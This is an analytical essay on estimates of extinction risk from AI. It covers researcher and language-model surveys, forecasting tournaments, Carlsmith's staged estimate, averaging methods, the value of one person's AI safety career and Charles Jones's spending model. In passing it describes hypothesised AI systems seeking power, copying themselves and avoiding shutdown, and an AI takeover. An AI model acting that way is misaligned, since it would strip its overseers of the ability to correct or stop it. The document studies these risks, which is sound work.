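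Newer surveys of researchers are smaller, and most do not produce a comparable probability. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible, but a "major risk" could include outcomes far less severe than extinction. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg gave 60 to 80%, others thought the risk low, and some said that nobody knows enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

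Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of researchers named extinction as their greatest worry when they could name any worry they liked. This is compatible with the median estimate of 5% in the other survey, since a person can think extinction quite possible and still worry more about harm that is already happening.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can switch off, and the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or people who are already worried might seek them out. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the safety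 researchers came from a single fellowship, so the survey is better evidence of what each group believes than of how large each group is.

The language models' estimates vary far less than people's. The middle 90% of their answers lie between 3.5% and 15.8%, while those of the human researchers run from 0 to 70%. Kauk does not treat these as 241 independent judgements, because the models learned from overlapping text that probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or the like. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. This may be related to capability, but it is not yet a reason to change one's own estimate.

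### Two per cent or one in thirty million

The tournament's organisers also surveyed members of the public, who gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' answer and the experts'. The organisers then asked the same people again, this time giving examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and requesting answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

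The answer changed by a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

The format and the examples changed at the same time, so part of the effect may come from the format alone. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a "5% chance" less threatening than "1 in 20 people". Someone with a fixed amount of worry would then name a smaller probability in the second format. But this can hardly account for a factor of 600,000, and the examples probably explain most of the difference. When the organisers later removed the rarest examples from the list, several people gave the lowest number that was left. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you have mentioned", whatever that number was. One reader of the tournament's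 announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving the same examples as percentages.

Officials can have the same trouble. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Karger remarks that she may have chosen a number that merely sounded low.

Neither of the public's answers deserves much weight. The format may also have influenced the experts, but nobody had tested this when Karger gave the interview. One of the institute's employees expects a smaller effect on them, since most experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. An effect a hundredth as large would reduce the AI experts' 3% to 1 in 200,000.

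### Multiplying stages

Breaking the disaster into stages shows what a person's estimate depends on. The best-known estimate of this kind is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It considers one route to catastrophe by 2070, in which AI systems that can plan and act strategically pursue goals that people did not intend. Each credence in the table assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened.

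| Stage | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This leaves humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% |
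| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Its last stage includes outcomes in which humanity permanently loses control but survives, so the figure is not a probability of extinction.

A convincing story can seem more likely than it is, and writing down its stages guards against this. If each of six stages seems 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story feels likely, but its probability is only 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Adding a convincing detail lowers the probability further, even though it makes the story more vivid.

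The method can also produce estimates that are too low. In 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about an even chance at each, and multiplied these to get roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result does not prove that 2% was wrong, but the even chances were suspicious, because a candidate who has cleared five hurdles that people expected to stop him probably has a better than even chance of clearing the sixth. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

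A simple case shows how large the error can be. Suppose a disaster has two stages, and you are evenly split between a dangerous world, where each stage has a 90% chance, and a safe world, where each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each stage has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 25%. But the right answer is

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41%

The multiplication goes wrong because the first stage, if it happens, is evidence that you live in the dangerous world. Given the first stage, the chance of the second is 82%, and 50% × 82% is again 41%. Carlsmith's method is sound because his credences are conditional in this way, but people find it hard to imagine that five alarming things have already happened and then judge the sixth.

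Small misjudgements also compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five credences gives a result of 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8%. The product also covers only the route that the stages describe, so it leaves out, for instance, a group that uses an obedient AI to design a plague. If all other routes together had a 3% chance, independent of Carlsmith's, the total would be about 8%.

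### No reference class and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use any of these estimates. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a personal record of good forecasts, but that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

Past cases help only if they resemble the new one. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of comparable cases such as other drivers in the same city. Choosing a different set might change the answer by 20%. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths, but none of these shows whether people can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that resemblance is a matter of degree, since no event exactly repeats another. A theory could make up for the lack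 of similar cases, as it does for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that tournament participants had written, they found much the same speculation that anyone might offer.

They also make a political argument. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, especially when the restrictions burden some people more than others. "A forecaster with a good record says 3%" is not a reason that a company can examine or dispute. This seems right, but it applies to a bare number, not to an estimate given with stages, evidence and a range. Critics can use Carlsmith's table, for example, to identify the specific stage they dispute.

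### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the appeal to a good record because one cannot tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions and know the true probability of each event. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event whose true chance is one in a million.

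The usual way to score them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. For an event of true probability p below 1%, G's expected score is worse than F's by (0.01 − p)². Such events are rare, so over all questions the average difference is only

0.01³ / 3 ≈ 3 in 10 million

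Luck changes the score on a single question by something like 0.3, about a million times F's expected advantage. The effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes about a million squared, or a trillion, questions to be reasonably sure that F will score better. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it takes about a hundred million.

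Other tests need fewer questions. When F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck affects both equally, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If all the questions are about events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events implies about a 5% chance that none will happen. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will. Karger describes similar research, in which people estimate the chances of rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings.

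So exaggeration of small probabilities can sometimes be detected, but ordinary forecasting records do not show it because they rarely include questions about such unlikely events. A forecaster who passed the harder test might still exaggerate the danger from AI, because judging the risk of bee stings well is poor preparation for judging the risk from AI. The example of F and G therefore adds less to the case than the lack of a reference class does.

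Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect these estimates to be too high. People who think that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens can never recover, so an unsure forecaster may prefer a number that is too high. They acknowledge reasons for underestimation but leave them aside, because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. If they had to trust one group, they would choose the superforecasters, since past research found forecasting experts more accurate than specialists. The 2025 check weakens the case for that preference, because the two groups were about equally accurate.

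### Deciding without a number

One reader replied that the uncertainty also applies to optimists, who have no reference class either. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restricting AI would do more harm than good, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

A government that refuses to estimate the risk will also still do something. Suppose a precaution would eliminate a tenth of the chance that AI kills everyone, and its cost is as bad as 10,000 deaths. It is worth adopting if

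p × 1/10 × 8 billion > 10,000

which means that p, the chance of extinction, must be above 1 in 80,000. A government that rejects the precaution acts as though the chance were lower, whatever it says about forecasts. Its members may really have another reason, such as doubt that the precaution would work, but that doubt is also a judgement about probability. Tetlock, who led the original research on superforecasters, and his co-authors raise this point in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) against critics who prefer precaution to forecasting. They ask how anyone can justify extreme sacrifices to avoid a disaster without some tacit view of how probable it is.

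Narayanan and Kapoor can put off the question by favouring policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. But governments also have to accept or reject policies that are worth having only if the risk is considerable.

Stating numbers can also show two people what would change their minds, which a phrase like "I am not very worried" does not. In the institute's study of 22 people, the sceptics gave a 1% chance that independent testers would find, by 2030, that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happened, their estimate of the danger would rise from 0.1% to 1%. People who disagree about the numbers may also agree about what to do. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader of Hanania argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response.

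### Averaging a hundredfold disagreement

Suppose you think that the right figure is either 10% or 0.1%, and you cannot tell which. If w is your credence in the higher figure, your overall probability of extinction is

w × 10% + (1 − w) × 0.1%

The mean probability weights each of the two figures by how much you believe it. With eight billion lives at stake, the expected number of deaths is 800 million under the higher figure (10%) and 8 million under the lower one (0.1%). With those same weights, the average of the two tolls equals the mean probability times eight billion. Using the median instead can give a very different number.

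| Credence in the 10% figure | Mean | Median | Expected deaths, using the mean | Using the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09% | 0.1% | 87 million | 8 million |
| 40% | 4.06% | 0.1% | 325 million | 8 million |
| 60% | 6.04% | 10% | 483 million | 800 million |
| 90% | 9.01% | 10% | 721 million | 800 million |

The median equals the lower figure until your credence in the higher one reaches one half, and equals the higher figure from then on. In the second row, using the median understates the expected toll by a factor of forty, even though you think the higher figure is nearly as likely to be right as the lower one.

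Surveys usually report medians. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5%, but Kauk gives the mean as 16.2%, more than three times as high. A few extreme answers can raise a mean considerably. About one researcher in twenty gave 70% or more, and those answers alone contribute at least 3.5 percentage points to the mean. Some may come from people who misread the question or wanted to make a statement. But unlike the payoff in Pascal's mugging, which has no limit, an answer can't be above 100%, so one person in a hundred can raise the mean by at most one percentage point.

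To calculate expected value, you need the mean of your own credences, which equals the survey's mean only if you find every respondent equally believable. Someone who puts 95% of their trust in the superforecasters' 0.38% and 5% in the AI experts' 3% should use 0.51%. The mean is the right number to multiply by the size of an outcome, though Narayanan and Kapoor complain in a footnote that scoring rules encourage an unsure forecaster to report a mean when the median might better express what the forecaster believes.

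Some forecasters combine estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds. For 10% and 0.1%, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 999, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 95, or roughly 1%, compared with 5.05% for the ordinary mean. An advantage of this method is that if everyone multiplies their odds by the same likelihood ratio when new evidence arrives, the result is the same whether they combine their estimates before or after. The method suits forecasters who interpret the same evidence with small, separate errors. It is less suitable when one side understands the world correctly and the other does not, and the hundredfold disagreement about AI looks more like this second case. The groups in the 2022 tournament and the later study mostly understood each other and kept their views, while Field found two separate views of what AI is. If the two sides are equally likely to be right, 1% is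 an estimate that neither side believes and gives too low an expected toll.

On the tournament's short-run questions, the median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. This shows the benefit of combining forecasts, but not whether the median is more accurate than other averages.

### Forecasts that already assume a response

Even an accurate forecast may be the wrong number to use in an expected value calculation, which compares the chance of disaster if people act with the chance if they do not. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid heading for the Earth. If astronomers were certain that people would deflect it, they would put the chance of an impact near zero, but people would still need to deflect it.

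Forecasts about AI mix the two. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of some AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a low estimate of the danger may depend on such restrictions. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% if governments do nothing and 0.2% if they act, and a forecaster is 90% sure that they will act. The forecast is then

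0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%

Yet acting lowers the risk by 4.8 percentage points, about seven times the forecast of 0.68%. A politician who assumes that action can lower the risk by at most 0.68 percentage points will badly undervalue acting.

Climate researchers can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI development without safety work is harder to describe, because companies need controllable products anyway. The panel's separate answers for slow and rapid progress are closer to what decision-makers need, but the difference of eight percentage points between them does not measure the benefit of a policy that slows AI down. Progress might be slow because powerful systems turned out to be hard to build, and such a world could be safer for reasons that no government can bring about.

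## One person's decision to work on AI safety

A government considering a precaution can ask how much it would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. The same question is harder for a researcher thinking of changing fields, because one career will change that chance very little, if at all.

### A mathematician changes fields

In July 2026, the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. He then announced that he was leaving mathematics to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that Tsimerman instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area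 for a semester, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving.

Tsimerman was very worried that AI could kill everyone, and he also saw little future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicts that AI will be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. If he is right, he gives up less by leaving mathematics, but he can also achieve less in AI safety, because an AI that outdoes mathematicians at number theory may soon outdo them at the mathematics of safety too. He could reply that the next two years matter most, or that people will still have to decide what to ask the AI to prove.

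Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* reports that some colleagues called his choice a betrayal of mathematics, and others thought it naive to expect to change OpenAI from within. Only the second criticism bears on how much good he could do, and founding a separate institute partly addresses it.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the institute's scientific advisory panel although he was less worried than Tsimerman. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they will save more than eight million lives in expectation. This figure is right only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk were 10% and mathematicians removed a thousandth of it, the expected number would be about 800,000. The eight million is also a collective total, so if a thousand mathematicians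 took part, the average share would be 8,000 lives. Tsimerman accepts that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, at least in the short term, but thinks the danger requires help from everyone who can give it.

### A coin toss at the end of time

Someone who gives up a career to have a small influence on an enormous outcome may worry that they have fallen for Pascal's mugging. People often reassure them that an AI disaster is not improbable. For example, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

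In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains why this reassurance is not enough. In his story, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says he can make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You are almost certain he is lying. He points out that the disaster he is offering to prevent has a 50% chance of happening. This is true, but it gives you no reason to pay, because your wallet is still almost certain to make no difference to the coin.

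What matters is the probability of making a difference, which is the chance that a particular act changes the outcome. An act can also cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, so

fall in risk = P(you prevent the disaster) − P(you cause it)

A low overall risk limits how much good you can do, since nobody can remove more than one percentage point from a 1% risk, but you may be unable to reduce even a high risk.

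Thornley still thinks the probability is high enough that the charge doesn't apply to AI safety work. The outcome is undecided, and you are at most about four steps away from the presidents and company heads who will influence it. But your chance of influencing them from that distance could vary widely. Suppose that changing one leader's mind would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If you have a 1-in-10 chance of getting your message past each step, you have a 1-in-10,000 chance of changing the leader's mind, and the expected number of lives saved is 8,000. If the chance at each step is 1 in 100, the expected number is 0.8.

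Some readers replied that people who mention the high risk are usually discussing what society should do. A government can probably reduce a large risk from AI, so the missing premise is easy to accept in that debate, and Thornley agreed. The premise is much harder to accept when the question is what one person should do.

Another reader changed the story so that people can make a vast number of payments. Each has a tiny chance of helping, but together they are certain to save everyone. Someone who refuses every payment because its chance of helping is tiny then sends everyone to hell. Operators who could stop an asteroid would make the same mistake if they let it hit because each ignored a tiny chance of stopping it. The reply applies to AI safety if researchers' contributions add up, as they may when many people work on parts of one problem.

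In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) applies the same reasoning to work on preventing extinction. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, she argues that people who would ignore one person's chance of making a difference should consider the chance that everyone working on the problem makes a difference together. Someone who maximises expected value does not need this step, because they already count the individual's chance.

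### Ten thousand careers

Suppose that 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The average share is

1% / 10,000 = 1 in a million

or 8,000 expected lives, counting only people now alive. At $4,000 a life, someone would have to give $32 million to a bednet charity to save as many.

But one more person usually adds less than the average. As a reader of the forum post *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* pointed out, 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 have. Another post, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, allows for this by assuming that the total benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. If the same is true here, n people lower the risk by

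1% × ln(n) / ln(10,000)

The first 100 people then achieve half of the total reduction. The 10,000th person lowers the risk by about 1 in 9.2 million, which saves 870 lives in expectation. Someone who joined when the field had 350 people, the size that *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses, would have saved about 25,000. So a person's impact depends heavily on how many others already work on AI safety.

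It also depends on ability. In one of the post's models, a tenth of the researchers do nine tenths of the good, so the median researcher does only about a ninth as much as the average. Newcomers who have no idea how they will compare should use the average to estimate their impact, but those who learn that they are typical should use the median. Tsimerman has better reasons than most to expect an unusually large impact, although a talent for number theory may not carry over to AI safety.

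Finally, the work may do harm. Suppose it has a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times what it would be if the work were sure to help. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except the first row's assumption of equal shares.

| Assumption | Fall in risk | Expected lives saved | Equivalent gift to bednets |
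|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has an equal share | 1 in a million | 8,000 | $32 million |
| You are the 10,000th to join, with diminishing returns | 1 in 9.2 million | 870 | $3.5 million |
| Your work has a 30% chance of doing equal harm | 1 in 23 million | 350 | $1.4 million |
| You know that you are a typical researcher | 1 in 210 million | 38 | $150,000 |

Saving 38 people would be a remarkable use of one's life. But someone who could give more than $150,000 to bednets over a career in another job would do more good by staying there, at least if only people now alive count. The same choice looks absurd under the figures in the first row, but the figures in both rows depend on the assumption that the first 10,000 people cut the risk by a full percentage point when their work helps.

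### Elections and engine failures

People accept odds like these in politics. In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Wiblin puts the chance that a volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The odds in the first two rows of the table fall within that range. Wiblin guesses that a talented person who spends their life trying to avert a global catastrophe has a chance of success only ten to a hundred times lower than the volunteer's, and that the benefit would be much larger. People may doubt that volunteering is worth the effort, but he has never heard anyone dismiss it merely because it offers a small chance of a large benefit.

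The same reasoning can justify voting. If your vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 60 million people, voting is worth $600 to the country. In a country twice as large, your chance would be roughly half as high but twice as many people would benefit, so your vote would be worth about the same.

A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, so airliners have at least two, and pilots practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before take-off. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and a pilot who skipped the practice would probably still land safely. Yet nobody considers this practice a case of Pascal's mugging. Astronomers also search for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of such an impact is only about one in ten million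 to one in a million per century.

These examples are a good answer to the objection that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to bother with. If the danger from AI, or one person's influence on it, is a thousand times smaller than people think, the work is a thousand times less valuable, but not automatically worthless.

The examples of voting, airline safety and the asteroid search do not show that anyone's chance of preventing an AI disaster is one in a million. Political scientists can use past results to estimate how often an election is close, and a vote for a candidate always adds to that candidate's total. Airlines have records of engine failures, and a precaution that prevents one crash per million flights will prevent about ten over ten million flights. The asteroid search is a closer comparison, because people would have few chances to learn from planet-wide disasters. But astronomers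 can count asteroids and study past impacts, while AI safety researchers have no record of averted catastrophes.

### A number without data

The strongest argument against relying on these calculations is that no data support the estimate of how much one person lowers the risk. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* concludes that one more career lowers it by at least one in a million. Its simplest model gives an estimate of ten in a million, but only because of the assumption that expanding the field from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by ten percentage points. If the expansion lowered it by a hundredth of a percentage point, the estimate would be a thousand times smaller. The post calls its models "extremely naive", and they are useful mainly for showing how the estimate depends on the assumptions.

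It is also unclear whether the work helps at all. Readers of *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* list several ways it could do harm. Safety research might make leaders feel safer than they are, or prevent small accidents that would have led to better safeguards. Warnings about AI may have sped up the technology by encouraging people to found OpenAI and DeepMind. Tsimerman hopes that mathematicians can prove that systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways. Such a proof would be very valuable if it applied to the real system, but a proof about a simplified version might persuade a company to release the real one too soon.

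Cohen, a critic of predictions of AI doom, objects that people can tell equally plausible opposite stories. One is that AI might bring about a utopia, so we should hurry. Another is that AI safety work could postpone a catastrophe for centuries, so refusing to do it would be a mistake. Cohen recommends working on the safety problems of present systems, which at least lets researchers see whether their methods work. However, methods that work now may fail on more capable systems.

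The 10,000th person in the example would still save 17 lives in expectation if they had a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm. But nobody can distinguish 51% from 49% by reflection alone, and if the chances were reversed, the same career would on average cause 17 deaths.

Adding more people does not necessarily remove this uncertainty. If each of many researchers has an independent 70% chance of helping, the good will almost certainly outweigh the harm. If they all rely on the same idea, and it has a 70% chance of being right, they will either all help or all do harm. The expected value is the same in both cases, but a larger group makes success more certain only in the first.

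A reader of Wiblin's post suggested asking people who want support for a catastrophe-prevention project to show a serious achievement in mathematics or computer science, which would be easy for a real expert and hard for a fraud. Tsimerman easily meets this standard, which sets him apart from the mugger, but his medal is not evidence that his new work will reduce the risk. A researcher can learn more by comparing particular projects. For example, work that also makes existing systems more capable carries a danger that independently testing those systems may avoid. Such comparisons may give reasons to think one project is more likely to help than another, though they will not produce a precise probability.

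### Wanting to be sure of doing some good

The philosopher Hilary Greaves told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people who want to be certain of making a difference should not work on preventing extinction. Even on the equal-share figure, a researcher has a 99.9999% chance of having no effect on whether humanity survives.

This kind of caution is unusual because it concerns the difference you make, not how well the world goes. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes it from a wish to avoid the worst outcomes, which favours work to prevent extinction, and from distrust of uncertain probabilities, which counts against that work.

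In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue that insisting on being sure that you personally make a difference can conflict with benevolence. Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 possible vaccines works and would save ten million people. Each of 10,000 scientists can either test a different vaccine or save 100 people for certain. If they all choose the certain option, they save one million people in total. If they all test vaccines, they are certain to save ten million, although 9,999 of them will test a vaccine that doesn't work.

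This is a good reason for a benevolent person not to demand personal success. But the vaccine scientists know that one of them will succeed, whereas the 10,000 people working on AI safety together have at most about a 1% chance of preventing extinction, and they may do harm.

Someone who wants to be fairly sure of doing some good therefore has a strong reason to donate to bednets, either instead of working on AI safety or alongside it. A safety researcher who gives $4,000 a year to bednets for 40 years can expect the donations to save about 40 lives, slightly more than in the last row of the table, whether or not the research succeeds.

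## Charles Jones's estimate of what society should spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much a country should spend on AI safety. He bases the value of a life on what the United States government will accept, which is a safety rule that costs about $10 million for each American death it prevents. By comparison, a donor can save a life with bednets for about $4,000. Jones's main calculation counts only people now alive. Shulman and Thornley explain that a government might want such a calculation because the argument from future generations implies that people today should make extreme sacrifices, so a democratic government cannot use it to set policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on catastrophes.

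### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 drivers would each pay $100 for a road barrier that lowers each driver's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

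Jones multiplies this value by a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, which gives $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Because this is a single payment for the rest of one's life, he spreads it over 10 to 20 years and gets roughly 5 to 10% of income per year. He compares this with the nearly 4% of GDP that the United States lost in limiting the spread of Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

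The table repeats the calculation for smaller risks.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Value of removing the risk, per person | Share of one year's GDP | Share of GDP each year for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | 118% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 12% | 0.59% |
| 0.001% | $100 | 0.12% | 0.006% |

In this simple version, the amount never falls to zero. Even the last row comes to about $1.8 billion a year for the United States. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. But the table gives the most that people should pay to remove the risk completely, and no one offers a way to do that.

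### The model and its results

In Jones's model, people spend a share s of their income on AI safety every year for ten years. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or does not. The risk is then

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(10s)]

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of this removable part that one full year's GDP would remove. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending 10% of GDP for ten years, which adds up to one year's GDP, would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

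People should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would if they consumed it. Jones writes this condition as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a cautious guess of 0.01 for η and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

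Optimal spending in the full model is much higher, at 15.8% of GDP each year. It is 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises the figure to 29.5%.

Since the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values. He let the risk vary from 0 to 2%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and both φ and ξ from zero to one or nearly one. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones recommends at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

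### A missing factor of ten

Spending 15.8% of income on AI risk fails a cost-benefit test on the paper's own numbers. Doing so for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The model values life after those ten years at about 122 years of income, allowing for ageing and a small discount on the future. Reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is therefore worth about 0.41 years of income, so people would pay nearly four times what the reduction is worth.

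The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years' income. The remaining life is worth about 12 units of ten years' income, not 122. With this correction, the best amount to spend against a 1% risk is zero, because the first dollar buys a reduction in risk worth only 42 cents. The best amount is also zero in every variation Jones reports that leaves out future generations.

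| Risk without spending | Share of GDP each year, Jones's formula | With the units corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

Recommended spending falls to zero at a risk of about 0.24% in Jones's formula and about 2.4% in the corrected one. Under the corrected formula, someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction within a decade can still justify spending 8.3% of GDP. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% cannot justify spending even 1% of GDP, unless they count future people or think safety spending works better than Jones assumes. With Jones's one future generation included, the corrected recommendation at a 1% risk is about 4.9% of GDP.

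### How much risk a dollar removes

The effectiveness of spending has the least evidence behind it. Economists can study what people pay for safety, and researchers have at least asked experts how likely extinction is. But nobody has measured how much each dollar spent lowers that probability, and Jones's values of one half for φ and ξ are guesses.

Given the model's other figures, spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 1 in 4 million. Jones's guesses imply that the first billion lowers it by about 1 in 9 million, which is not enough. Greaves and MacAskill, in their argument about the far future, guessed that $1 billion would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. The benefit to Americans now alive would then be nearly 40 times the cost, even though they assumed a total risk of only 0.1%.

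Jones's curve also makes the hundred-billionth dollar almost as effective as the first, but a sensible funder would start with the best projects. A few billion dollars might therefore be well worth spending even where optimal spending in the corrected model is zero. The corrected result is a reason to doubt the case for $310 billion, but it doesn't show that $100 million is enough.

More detailed models have the same gap. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. But Gan bases these scenarios on people's judgements about risk, so they do not supply the missing measurement.

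Running a model 10 million times does not supply it either, because the runs reflect the ranges that Jones chose. Averaging the results is also a problem. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which run resembles the real world, and the average of the best budgets for each run may not be the best single budget. With the units corrected, the first dollar returns roughly 50 cents on average over Jones's main ranges, so the best single budget is zero. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the first dollar returns roughly $2.40.

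### What extra income is worth

Besides spending money on safety, people could try to avoid an AI catastrophe by not using the most advanced AI, but they would then lose its benefits. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk those benefits are worth.

Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In the model, society should keep using it until

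value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / annual risk

The right-hand side is 10% / 1%, or 10. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so the left-hand side is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra income. How quickly it rises depends on γ, a number economists use to describe how fast extra income loses its value.

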